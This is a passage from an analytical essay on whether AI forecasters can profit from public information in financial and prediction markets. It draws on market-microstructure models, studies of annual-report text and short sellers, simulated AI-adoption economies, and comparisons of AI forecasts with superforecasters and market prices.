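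Many of those people are not professionals. Kalshi has said that large institutions account for about 5% of matched bids and that more than 2,000 smaller market makers supply the rest. Several of the biggest stock-trading firms stayed out during the period, partly because they could not hedge. The small market makers have probably not all studied every contract closely.

Prices can still be right when many bettors are casual or one-sided. Before the 2024 US election, Kalshi's volume came from communities that voted nearly three to one against the candidate its market favoured, and men supplied 97% of it. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) nevertheless found no obvious sign that the traders' demographics had biased the prices. The market was large and closely watched, and anyone who spotted an error could make a lot of money by correcting it.

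Thin markets, where little money changes hands, are more promising if most of the traders are casual and few are informed. With 10% informed instead of 20%, the quotes in the example narrow to 45 and 55 cents, so a smaller disagreement is enough to trade on. Errors also last longer, because the market maker needs about 150 trades on average, instead of 40, to become 95% sure of the right answer. At five trades a day, that takes a month. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites a field study by Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) in which informed traders were a small minority, and markets without any informed traders forecast less well.

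In a thin market, insiders can make up a high share of traders. If the other traders are sensitive to price, this can drive them away until no ask price lets the market maker break even. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, this happens when 30% of traders are informed. On Kalshi, the contracts that bettors overpaid for most also had the most informed trading, so a forecaster cannot just trade wherever casual bettors do. It would do better on questions that nobody can answer just by asking an insider.

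The profits are small too. If noise trading in the share example falls from 10,000 shares to 100, a trader who knows the value exactly earns $100 on average instead of $10,000. A trader whose reading of the public record explained a tenth of the variance would earn about $32 before fees. No firm would assign an analyst to that market, which is one reason its price might stay wrong, but a run of FutureSearch's system cost $8.

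## The case against a fixed ceiling: public information is costly to use

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) found that the average annual report of a US company ran to about 44,000 words between 1995 and 2014. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, posts these reports online for free. Investors downloaded the average report from its site only 28 times immediately after the company filed it, although some will have read it through services such as Bloomberg.

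Company reports are free to obtain, but using them takes time and money. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) argues that, for an investor, learning from a report is therefore much like buying private information. A market that is efficient in Fama's semi-strong sense should already have priced everything in a report, because it is all public. According to the paper, Fama's definition only works for information that takes no time or money to use.

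### Three costs of using a free document

An investor first has to know that a disclosure exists. She may miss a filing on the day it appears, or may never have learned that annual reports cover some events from after the end of the financial year. She then has to extract the fact in a form she can use. Blankespoor and colleagues call this step acquisition, though the fact is already public. It takes little effort for a director's share sale, more for a number in a footnote, and still more for a change in a chief executive's tone of voice on a conference call. Finally, she has to integrate the fact into a valuation, and more work on this step keeps improving the estimate.

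These costs must be substantial, because investors pay data companies such as Compustat for figures that are already in the filings, and still have to work out what the figures mean. *Information processing costs* (Blankespoor and deHaan, 2025), a later summary, describes deciding what information you want as the first step. This step applies to AI forecasters too, since an agent that can open any page on the internet still has to choose which ones to open.

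Time spent on one report also leaves less time for others. Blankespoor and colleagues looked at days when many companies announce earnings at once, and found signs that even sophisticated investors have to ration their attention. Computing capacity is limited too, because a firm that buys enough for the busiest day leaves much of it idle the rest of the year. Managers sometimes exploit these limits by choosing when and how to disclose bad news so that fewer people notice it.

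AI probably won't reduce the three costs equally. Simonian expects language models to save a lot of time reading and comparing long documents, but doubts they can fully replicate the judgement investors develop over decades. If so, awareness and extraction costs will fall sooner than integration costs.

### What a processing cost leaves in the price

When traders can work out θ from public filings, the Grossman–Stiglitz condition leaves a reward for analysis alone. Suppose the work usually costs $5,000, with $2,000 spent on finding and extracting the fact and $3,000 on integrating it. A trader whose AI cuts the cost of finding and extracting the fact by 90% is $1,800 better off each period than her competitors, or $2,700 better off if it cuts the integration cost by 90% instead.

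Cheap processing might be worth more on facts that nobody currently works out. To a trader with the same attitude to risk as before, a fact that explains 1% of the variance in a share's payoff is worth about $500 if the price doesn't reflect it at all. If learning it takes $5,000 of an analyst's time, nobody will, and the price won't reflect it. A trader whose program could learn it for $10 would gain about $490. Doing the same for a thousand unrelated companies would gain nearly half a million dollars, as long as the trader's own orders were too small to move the prices. The other traders need not have made a mistake, because the fact would have cost them more to learn than it was worth.

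### Public facts that prices missed

In November 1997, the journal Nature published results for a cancer drug from EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, and EntreMed's shares rose 28% to $15.25. By Friday 1 May 1998, they were at about $12. That Sunday, the New York Times reported that this drug and another from the company had made large tumours in mice shrink and disappear by cutting off their blood supply. The shares touched $85 on Monday, closed at $51.81, and stayed above $30 for three weeks. EntreMed's finance chief said that the article had made more people aware of the research and that there were no new findings behind the rise, according to the Los Angeles Times story *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*.

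This is hard to explain unless becoming aware of public information takes some effort, but the November price was not necessarily too low. One analyst told the Los Angeles Times that people had become "overly excited", and if he was right, the May price was too high. Someone who understood the Nature paper and bought at $15.25 would have lost a fifth of their money by 1 May. By the following Monday they would have been up 240%, because of an editor's decision that they could not have predicted from the science.

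Evidence from thousands of companies is more useful than one striking case. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, and the shares they sell most heavily tend to do badly afterwards. In *How are shorts informed?*, Engelberg, Reed and Ringgenberg (2011) studied the source of this advantage. They matched short sales of about 3,000 companies' shares on the New York Stock Exchange, from January 2005 to July 2007, with company news in the Dow Jones archive.

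If short sellers relied on tips, they would sell before the news came out, but they hardly did. Short sales averaged about 20% of trading and were only 0.3 percentage points higher than usual on the day before bad news. Heavy short selling predicted lower returns over the next 20 trading days. This link was about twice as strong on days with news, and four times as strong on days with bad news. News days made up 22% of the sample but accounted for 45% of the short sellers' predictive power.

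Engelberg and colleagues also considered two explanations that would give short sellers less credit. The first was that heavy short selling might only reflect buying by overexcited customers, because market makers sell short to fill other people's orders. But the short sales that predicted returns came from other traders, and those by market makers predicted very little. The second was that trading might have been cheaper on news days, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened by nearly 5% on those days, as the Glosten–Milgrom model predicts when more of the traders are informed.

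A portfolio that followed the short sellers only when there was news would have returned about 60% over the two and a half years, compared with 40% for one that followed them every day. Both figures exclude trading costs, and nobody could have run these portfolios at the time, because the short-selling data came out with a delay. The data also show when short sellers traded but not what they knew. A fund that had spent months interviewing a company's former employees might well wait to sell until a poor earnings report confirmed its suspicions.

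Cohen and colleagues come closer to testing public information alone, because their signal was text that anyone could download. They compared each quarterly and annual report with the same company's report from a year earlier, using four measures of similarity. One measure divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five words out of six and score 0.83. The first sentence and "We expect weakness in sales" share two words out of eight and score 0.25.

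They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the fifth of companies whose reports had changed least and shorting the fifth whose reports had changed most. The alpha was between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or up to 7% a year. When they compared only the risk-factor sections, the alpha was 1.88% a month. Prices barely moved when the reports came out. The returns came over the following months, as investors learned from earnings and news stories what the changes had suggested.

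One of their examples is Baxter, a medical products company. Its report for 2008 warned that "additional charges" might be necessary for its Colleague infusion pump. The next report, filed on 23 February 2010, changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not move for two months. Then the New York Times reported that regulators were getting tougher on such pumps and, soon afterwards, that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

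The regulator's download records allow a more direct test of inattention. When more investors downloaded a company's new report together with the previous year's, the share price reacted more at the time of filing, and changes in the text between the two reports predicted less of the price's later movement. These changes also predicted lower earnings and even bankruptcies, which analysts had not allowed for in their forecasts.

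This is good evidence that prices did not reflect some public text, but processing costs explain only part of it. One of the four measures came from the document comparison tool in Microsoft Word. If comparing two reports costs so little, the Grossman–Stiglitz condition allows only a tiny reward for doing it, much less than 7% a year on companies that were often worth billions of dollars. Investors seem not to have thought of comparing the reports at all. An AI system that can cheaply think of such ideas and test them might profit even where the processing was never expensive.

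### When more computation acts like more information

Traders may differ in how much they can do with even a simple list of past prices. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, suggest that a market should count as efficient only relative to some resource, such as memory or computing time. It is efficient for a given amount of memory if no strategy limited to that amount can make a profit.

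Suppose a share's daily moves come in groups of three. On the first two days it goes up or down by $1 at random. On the third, it rises if those two moves were in the same direction and falls if they weren't. A trader who looks only at yesterday's move can't predict today's, which is equally likely to go either way whatever happened yesterday. A trader who looks at the last two days can predict every third move perfectly and half of the others by chance, and so is right two-thirds of the time overall. Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that for any length of memory, there is a market that is efficient for traders with that memory but not for traders who can remember one more day.

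Both traders have the same price history and therefore the same accuracy ceiling, but only one has enough computing power to reach it. To the other trader, she might as well have a private source. More computation can therefore substitute for θ when the rest of the market is far below that ceiling.

Traders with less memory can also create opportunities for those with more. In the model, a correct bet makes the next price move smaller, because the trader's order uses up some of the profit, and a wrong bet makes it larger. For example, a share's moves might repeat the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. After seeing −1 and then 1, a trader with two days' memory does best to bet on a fall, because the price falls next two times out of three. Her bets eliminate all the moves of size 1 but increase the last move from 2 to 3. In some markets, a trader with a longer memory then earns more than he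 could have if she had never traded. The model is very simple, since the two trade in turn and pay no costs, and real prices don't repeat a fixed sequence.

In *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, Maymin (2010) makes the bolder claim that if P does not equal NP, traders cannot have found every profitable pattern in past prices, and they fall further behind as the price history grows. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Someone who can bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out of the market each day has 3^n possible sequences of positions over n days. Checking whether one sequence made money takes a single pass through the prices, but a year of 250 trading days has about 10^119 possible sequences.

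Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, but nobody has published a proof. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. On the same day, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI developers were holding back results their models had found. If P equals NP, Maymin's argument would imply that past prices eventually stop being useful to anyone.

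Searching for a profitable strategy is easier than the number of possible sequences of trades suggests. One sequence will always match perfect hindsight, as Maymin acknowledges, so a real strategy has to be a fixed rule that uses only recent prices. Hasanhodzic and colleagues point out that in a simple market with a repeating pattern, the best such rule is easy to find by counting what usually followed each run of past moves. Approximate methods can also solve many difficult problems quickly. Maymin accepts this but replies that a market is still inefficient if even one strategy in a hundred is profitable and nobody has found it.

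Even if that is true, it doesn't much help someone building an AI forecaster, because a pattern that is too hard for every other trader to find is probably too hard for the forecaster as well. The forecaster can profit only from patterns that it can find and most other traders can't, so its success depends on how much more computing power it has than they do, or how much better its method is.

### Laboratory markets and other explanations

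*How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?* (Page and Siemroth, 2021) finds that prices in laboratory markets absorb almost all public information, which remains the strongest evidence for a ceiling. In those markets, awareness and extraction typically take no effort, and integration takes very little. The result therefore supports a ceiling for information that is easy to use, but it is weak evidence of one for information contained in thousands of long filings.

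Prices can fail to reflect traders' signals even when every signal is free, if the reasoning needed to combine them is hard enough. In the trading experiment in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, the median market gave the right answer a probability of nearly 100% when the signals were easy to combine. This fell to 73% when they were hard to combine and to 50%, no better than chance, when they were very hard to combine. The signals were private, so this result doesn't contradict Page and Siemroth, but it suggests that the difficulty of combining information can be an obstacle by itself.

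A price can also give public information too much weight. *Overweighting of public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforna, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2020) found that releasing a public signal in a laboratory market led traders to seek less information of their own and made prices less informative. Prices overweighted the signal partly because traders were thinking about how others would price the asset. A forecaster could profit in such a market by giving the public signal less weight than the price does. The same approach might have worked with EntreMed's stock in May 1998.

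Outside the laboratory, nobody knows what the right price was, so an apparent alpha may be a reward for risk. This objection is not very convincing against Cohen and colleagues, because it requires the companies that changed almost nothing in their reports to be riskier than the companies that rewrote them, which did worse. Trading costs don't seem to explain the result either, because the portfolio traded infrequently and the companies to be shorted were fairly large and cheap to borrow. Trading costs are a bigger problem for the short-selling portfolios, which replaced a twentieth of their holdings every day.

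Data mining is harder to rule out, because researchers who try enough strategies will find some that worked by luck. They usually check for this with the t-statistic, which is the estimated return divided by its standard error. The 1.88% monthly return from the risk factors section has a t-statistic of 2.76. Among 100 unrelated strategies with no real value, the chance that at least one would have a t-statistic that large, in either direction, is about 44%. For the 7% annual return from whole reports, which has a t-statistic of 3.59, the chance is about 3%. The 7% annual return is therefore more believable, though smaller, and the link with later earnings and bankruptcies makes luck a less likely explanation for it.

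Profitable patterns in share prices tend to weaken after researchers publish them, according to earlier work that Maymin cites. This would happen if the patterns had been luck, but also if they had been real and hard to notice, because traders would know where to look after publication.

AI makes real patterns easier to find, but it also makes the data-mining problem worse. A program that tests 1,000 worthless ideas overnight will find about six that look at least as strong as the risk factors result. Simonian argues that easier data processing could make markets less efficient because more traders would act on false patterns. They would be what Black calls noise traders, and a forecaster with stricter tests could profit by trading against them.

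## The case for a temporary advantage: many traders with similar AI

If one trader can use a program to find a fact for $10 when everyone else would need $5,000 of an analyst's time, she has a large advantage, but only until the others get a similar program. On the third view of public information, most of what AI can find in it will give only this kind of temporary advantage. Kyle's model of a single informed trader, extended to several, shows how fast the profit shrinks.

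### The same signal in many hands

Suppose M traders all learn v, and each chooses her order knowing that the other M − 1 will trade on it too. If each of the others orders x units and she orders z, she expects a profit of

(v − p₀ − λ(z + (M − 1)x)) · z

Choosing the best z, and then using the fact that all M traders are alike, gives

x = (v − p₀) / (λ(M + 1))

A lone trader moves the price, on average, half of the way from p₀ to v. Ten traders together move it ten-elevenths of the way. Each limits her order to protect the price she pays herself, but ignores the effect on the price the others pay. The market maker allows for the heavier informed trading, and solving for λ as before gives the traders a total profit of

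σvσu · √M / (M + 1)

Each of them earns this divided by M. With σvσu set to 1, the results are:

| Traders with the signal | Total profit | Profit for each | Share of v's variance the price reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.029 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 99% |

In the earlier share example, σvσu was $20,000 and the lone trader made $10,000 on average. A hundred traders who knew the same thing would make about $20 each.

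When analysis gets cheaper, more signals become worth looking for, but more traders can also afford to look for them. In that example, one forecaster's reading of the public record explains a tenth of the variance that the market maker leaves unexplained. Alone, she would make about $3,200, so nobody would do the reading if it took $5,000 of an analyst's time. A run of FutureSearch's system costs $8, and at that price 84 traders could do it without losing money. Together they would make about $680 and spend nearly all of it on computing, and the price would reflect 99% of what their reading revealed. In a thin market with a hundredth of the noise trading, only three traders could do it without losing money, and each would make about $9 before computing costs.

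These figures assume that all the forecasters make the same errors. Banerjee and Malikov (2025), in *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty*, model two traders whose errors are independent. By their formulas, two forecasters who each explain a tenth of the variance would make about $2,130 each if their errors were independent, compared with $1,490 if they made the same errors. A forecaster with an unusual method therefore loses less to crowding than an equally accurate one with a common method. Two systems built on the same language model would probably make similar errors and earn closer to $1,490 each.

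Traders could also avoid competing. Two traders who know v exactly would gain little by acting as one, since they would share 0.50 instead of 0.47, but a hundred would make five times as much as they would by competing. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which trading programs that learn through reinforcement colluded. If real trading programs did the same, profits would last longer than the table implies. But high profits wouldn't prove collusion. Banerjee and Malikov found that traders who are unsure how much noise trading to expect can earn more by competing than by colluding, because colluding traders respond to the uncertainty by cutting their orders more sharply.

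Competition also makes traders act faster. When Kyle's lone trader can trade repeatedly, her information enters the price gradually. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) shows that several traders with the same information trade so aggressively that the price reflects most of it very soon. As the time between trades approaches zero, the price reflects all of it immediately. Early experience with AI is consistent with this, since returns to trading on news with language models have fallen and one Kalshi trader has already exhausted the easy gains.

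### New facts and shared analysis

In Kyle's model, all the informed traders have the same signal, whereas in Shimao's each trader has a noisy private signal about an asset's value and sees a public record of past prices, payouts and economic indicators. More capable AI extracts more information from the record without adding to it. The traders' attitudes to risk and the asset's random supply are as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

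The better a forecaster analyzes the public record, the less she should adjust her forecast in response to a private estimate. Suppose a company's value has a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a private estimate of it has a standard deviation of 0.7. If she knows nothing else, she should move her forecast by 0.67 for each unit of change in the estimate. If she has also extracted two independent public signals, each with an error standard deviation of 1.5, she should move it by 0.52, and with twelve such signals, by 0.24.

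Her trading doesn't have to fall by as much, because better analysis also reduces her uncertainty, which encourages her to take larger positions. Shimao proves that when the clues and the payoff concern the same thing, traders still respond less to their clues on net when they first use better AI.

Shimao solved an example economy exactly to see how large the effect could be. At first, every trader's AI can read only the two latest economic indicators. Then 55% of traders upgrade to AI that can also read the indicators, prices and payouts of the three previous periods. Shimao measures how precisely someone could infer the traders' private news from the price after subtracting all public information. This precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when the traders upgrade, and then to 2.07 once everyone has retrained their AI on the resulting prices.

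The second fall comes from traders who never upgraded. Their AI learns from a price history that the better AI has changed, and the traders start to rely less on their own clues. Precision fell to 1.99 when Shimao let only these traders retrain, but rose slightly, to 2.27, when only the upgraded traders retrained.

However, the price becomes more useful to people with weak AI, because it now contains the results of analysis they can't do. Shimao separates the two effects with an identity:

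information the price gives to someone with basic analysis = information it would still give to someone with advanced analysis + advanced analysis that it passes on

The table applies this to the example economy, with values in nats. Halving the variance of what someone doesn't know corresponds to about 0.35 nats.

| Information in the price (nats) | Before the upgrade | After upgrading and retraining |
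|---|---|---|
| For someone with basic analysis | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| of which new facts | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| of which shared analysis | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The shared part can also be negative. If a price is the sum of an asset's value, a public factor and noise, a trader who knows the public factor can subtract it and learn more about the asset's value from the price than a trader who doesn't.

When the price reveals more of the analysis, traders have less reason to pay to do it themselves. Shimao values an upgrade with the same logarithmic formula that Grossman and Stiglitz used for θ, except that the trader buys computation instead of an observation. In the example, the value of upgrading falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 units of money as the better AI spreads. If nobody retrains, it falls to 0.0061.

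Shimao repeated the calculation with 180 sets of assumptions, such as more noise or more cautious traders. In the 147 cases that reached a stable equilibrium, the price always revealed fewer new facts and more analysis, and upgrading became less valuable. The theory doesn't guarantee this result. If adoption made prices harder to read for traders with basic AI but not for those with advanced AI, each upgrade would make the next one more attractive, which could lead to an arms race.

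### Simulated markets and real data

The calculation assumes that each trader's AI makes the best possible use of what it can read. Shimao dropped this assumption and simulated nine markets in which small neural networks learned from 16 periods of past data. The basic network had 200 adjustable parameters and the advanced one had 4,260. In each market, none, half or all of a fixed group making up 55% of traders used the advanced network, and all traders retrained six times on the prices their trading had produced.

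Shimao then calculated how much an outside investor, too small to affect the price, would gain by switching to the advanced network. The gain fell 44%, from 0.0213 when no one in the group had that network to 0.0119 when everyone did. With the same change in adoption, the price became 12.4% more useful to the basic network for forecasting payouts and 6.8% less useful to the advanced one.

The nine markets came from only three random starting points, and none had settled by Shimao's test after six more rounds of retraining on fresh data. The direction of the results was the same from every starting point, with longer training, and with two other ways of generating payouts. But the simulated traders hold an asset that pays out after one period, so the 44% is not an estimate for real shares.

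Shimao could test only part of the theory with real data. The test used a simple statistical model and a richer one to predict how far US companies' quarterly earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. The simple model had 14 inputs from company accounts and past share returns. The richer one added 40 more from longer histories and could find more complicated patterns. Shimao then gave both models the current share price, the company's market value and its latest monthly return. Across 58,807 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, each for one company in one quarter, these three inputs reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%.

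As the theory predicts, current market data helped more when the forecaster had extracted less from the public record. But the test doesn't measure what happens to prices when more investors adopt AI, because it compares two forecasters in the same market.

The same data suggest that better analysis may not earn a forecaster much money. Before either model was given the current price, the richer model's squared error was about 3% lower than the simple one's. Yet when companies announced their earnings, the part of the surprise that the richer model had predicted and the simple one hadn't moved share prices only 28% as much, per unit, as the part the richer model had missed. Investors may already have known what the richer model predicted, or that part of the surprise may have mattered less to the companies' long-term value. Shimao's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

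Shimao also compared two language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, on 50 cases from company records. Each model read a company's anonymized accounts and an invented research note that predicted either a bad earnings surprise or an equally good one. GPT-5.2 moved its forecast by 0.705 for each unit of change in the note, and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.684. When the models could also see the company's past share returns, the figures were 0.749 and 0.707, so the newer model responded about 6% less, nearly double the earlier gap.

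This would fit the theory if the newer model had learned more from the returns, but other results make that doubtful. Both models relied more on the note, not less, once they had the returns. In a separate check, the returns didn't improve statistical forecasts of these companies' earnings. In 20 earlier cases, most of the gap remained when Shimao substituted another company's returns. The comparison shows the two models treat a private clue differently, but it is weak evidence that better public analysis explains the difference.

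### Who will still gather the facts?

In Shimao's model the private clues are free, so traders use them less but keep receiving them. In real markets, clues cost money. In the example with the private estimate, the Grossman–Stiglitz formula implies that twelve public signals would cut what a trader should pay for the estimate by about three-quarters, if the price revealed nothing and no other risk affected the payoff. Some traders would stop buying it, so the price would reflect fewer new facts both because traders use their private clues less and because fewer traders have them.

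*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites Weller (2018), who showed that algorithmic trading can reduce the information that traders acquire, so that prices reflect less about companies' fundamentals. It also cites Dugast and Foucault (2025), who showed that abundant data makes prices more informative. These findings can both be right, because more data gives traders more to discover, while competition from algorithms can reduce the reward for discovering it. The balance may differ from one kind of fact to another. In Shimao's results, the same price can also become more informative for one reader and less informative for another.

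Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's concern, that AI will take readers away from publishers, applies to the public record itself. When publishers print only the truth, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet find that the flow of news is proportional to

(d / c)^(1/(ε − σ))

if the value of news to readers stays the same. Here d is the share of reading time that people spend with the publishers themselves, and c is the cost of producing news. The exponent depends on how steeply costs rise as a publisher produces more (ε) and how much more people read when there is more news (σ). With ε = 2 and σ = 0.5, halving d would reduce the flow of news by 37%. If AI also halved the cost of producing news, the two effects would cancel.

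The model leaves out subscriptions, a serious omission for financial news, which traders pay for. Free local and specialist reporting is probably more at risk, and an AI forecaster might use it for questions that no financial news service covers.

AI may also make false articles cheaper to produce. In the model, publishers print only the truth as long as lies aren't too cheap. If 60% of readers can recognize a lie and all readers value news equally, some publishers start to print lies once lies cost less than 40% as much as true articles. Forecasters that treated the lies as true would become less accurate. A forecaster that could recognize them would gain an advantage over those that couldn't, without gathering new information.

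### New mistakes from similar AI

The argument for a temporary advantage depends on other traders' AI correcting prices. Simonian expects it to create new pricing errors too, as more traders act on false patterns. Investors can now test millions of patterns at almost no cost, but finding out which ones are real is expensive.

Suppose traders test 10,000 patterns, of which 100 are real. A test that finds 80% of the real ones and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest will pass 80 real patterns and 495 false ones. Repeating the test on fresh data would leave 64 real patterns and about 25 false ones. In Simonian's version of the Grossman–Stiglitz equilibrium, prices stay wrong by enough for trading profits to cover the cost of this second test.

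Collecting enough fresh data to test a strategy can take years. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good, needs about four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Simonian points out that developers keep changing their language models, so the model that produced a signal may no longer be in use when the test ends. GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the models Shimao compared, came out less than a year apart. An investor can keep using an old version, but would then be competing against traders with newer ones.

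False patterns can also appear to work for a while. If many traders find the same one, their buying raises the price, which seems to confirm the pattern. Simonian expects this to happen more often as investors converge on similar AI models, because they will share blind spots as well as data. A trader who made different errors could profit by trading against them, but would have to stay solvent until the price corrected.

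Simonian argues that cheap analysis keeps producing new errors as traders correct the old ones, but he doesn't claim that any one advantage will last. In his simulation of signals based on the language companies use, a signal's useful life falls from several years to less than two when the rate at which it fades or other investors adopt it rises modestly. He doesn't measure how large the new errors are, so it isn't clear that they would pay for the work of finding them.

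*Equilibrium Information Aggregation Under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026) gives a more exact reason why some mispricing could last. The traders in its model learn from past data with a simple algorithm that keeps only the strongest relationships between variables. With three variables (the asset's value, its price and one private signal), the algorithm keeps the two strongest links and drops the third.

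If the price revealed almost everything, each trader's signal would be more closely related to the price than to the value. The algorithm would then drop the link between signal and value, and traders would ignore their own signals. But the price can't reveal signals that nobody trades on, so in equilibrium it has to stay inaccurate enough for some traders to keep using theirs. Ellis and colleagues prove that this inaccuracy remains even when there is almost no noise trading, whereas with perfect reasoners it would disappear. They conclude that traders with more sophisticated algorithms could keep an advantage. But the algorithm dates from 1968 and is much simpler than today's neural networks, so the result shows that such inaccuracy is possible but not how large it would be with current AI.

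Language models showed a similar weakness in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. Groups of three AI traders pooled their private signals well in simple cases but typically did no better than chance in the hardest one. That case was based on a puzzle in which people can see whether everyone else's face is dirty, but must use the others' actions to work out whether their own is. Letting the traders send messages, giving them more rounds of trading and telling them what had worked in earlier markets made no detectable difference.

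A later run used the strongest models of April 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They pooled the signals more often in the three easier cases, but not in the hardest. When they failed there, prices stayed near 50 cents instead of settling close to the wrong answer as before. A trader who could follow the reasoning could still have bought a contract worth $1 for about 50 cents.

In the main experiment, an agent made more profit when it scored higher on an index of general AI capability, and less when its group's average score was higher.

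## AI forecasts against prediction market prices

Prediction markets are a good place to test the three views. If an AI forecaster gets more out of public information than traders do, its forecasts should be more accurate than market prices from the same moment, or at least the two combined should be more accurate than the prices alone.

### How good the prices are

A study published in October 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million resolved questions from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. When these platforms gave events a probability of p%, the events happened about p% of the time. Tabarrok (2026) quotes the study's abstract in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

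A calibrated forecast can be easy to beat. Someone who says 30% every day in a city where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but a forecaster who looks at the sky can do better. The study also found systematic over- and underestimates in some important subject areas. Two of the four platforms are not ordinary markets, since Manifold's users bet play money and Metaculus combines people's forecasts without trading. To find out how good a price is, one has to compare it with a strong rival forecast.

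Kalshi sells contracts on the next day's highest temperature in various cities, each covering a narrow range such as 82–83°F. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, averaged these ranges, weighted by their prices, to get the market's forecast for 7,590 city-days across seven US cities. After the first hour of trading, the market's typical error was 2.44°F, about 10% lower than the 2.70°F error of the best public forecast at that time, the US weather service's National Blend of Models.

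Prices also hardly moved when a new public forecast came out. In Chicago, when the National Blend changed by 1°F, the market's forecast moved by about 0.02°F in the 45 minutes before and after. Across the seven cities, the National Blend moved about four times as far towards the market's forecast as the market's forecast moved towards the National Blend. A program that traded on each update after it came out would usually have been too late.

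Much of the market's lead came from combining public forecasts. Crosier also built a weighted combination of six of them, setting each day's weights using only data from earlier days. After the first hour, the market's error was only 3.1% lower than this combination's, so combining free forecasts could have closed about two-thirds of the gap. The rest may come from live readings, private weather models or a better way of combining the forecasts. Live readings seem to matter, because leaving the forecast that relies on them most out of the combination raises the market's lead on the morning of the day itself from 3.0% to 6.4%.

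This comparison concerns the average temperature that the prices imply. A market can get the average right and still overprice unlikely temperature ranges, which a careful trader could profit from.

### Why matching superforecasters is a different test

ForecastBench is the best-known comparison between AI and superforecasters, people with a record of ranking among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Half its questions come from data series such as economic statistics, and half come from forecasting platforms such as Manifold and Polymarket. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on the platform questions.

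The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It acknowledged that this estimate is getting less reliable and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable.

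Metaculus tests AI against people who are forecasting at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. A team of ten professional forecasters then beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points a question, a lead that Metaculus could not distinguish from chance. A year earlier, the professionals' lead had been 20 points. In the summer 2026 tournament, it was 0.26 points, which was also not statistically significant.

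These results show that AI has caught up, or nearly caught up, with very good human forecasters, but they don't show whether it can beat a market. For example, Alur and colleagues found that the Bridgewater system had a Brier score of 0.108 on ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. On questions from a real-money prediction market, it scored 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111.

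The platforms that supply ForecastBench's questions may have weaker prices. On the 76 platform questions Alur and colleagues examined, the median superforecaster scored 0.074, better than the price's 0.097. An AI that matched superforecasters on such questions would beat the price, but many of these prices come from people betting play money or not betting at all.

### The combination test

A forecast that is less accurate than the price can still be valuable if it is wrong on different occasions. The way to find out is to combine the two and see whether the result is better than the price alone. If g is the price and f is the AI's forecast, the combination is

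h = g + λ(f − g)

where λ is how far to move from the price towards the AI's forecast. At λ = 0 the AI is ignored, and at λ = 1 it replaces the price. With y as the outcome (1 or 0), the combination's expected Brier score is

E[(g − y)²] + 2λ · E[(f − g)(g − y)] + λ² · E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over many questions. The first term is the price's own score. The second is negative if the AI tends to be below the price when the price is too high and above it when the price is too low. The best λ is

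λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

so the AI deserves some weight whenever its disagreements with the price tend to point towards the outcome, even if most of them are too large.

For example, suppose an event has even odds until two independent clues appear. Traders have seen only a clue that is right 70% of the time, so the price is either 70 or 30 cents, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. An AI has seen only a clue that is right 65% of the time, so it forecasts 65% or 35% and scores 0.2275. The AI's forecast is worse than the price, but a forecast about a third of the way from the price to the AI's scores 0.2035, which is 3% better than the price.

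If the AI had instead copied the price and added small random changes, its score would be almost as good as the price's. But those changes would be unrelated to the price's errors, so the best λ would be zero. An AI's score alone therefore doesn't measure how much its forecasts would add for someone who can already see the price.

Alur and colleagues ran this test with λ limited to between 0 and 1. To score the combination on each question, they chose the weights using only the other questions. They also ran a small test on markets that were still open.

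| Questions | AI alone | Price alone | Combined | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from a real-money market, April–May 2025 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
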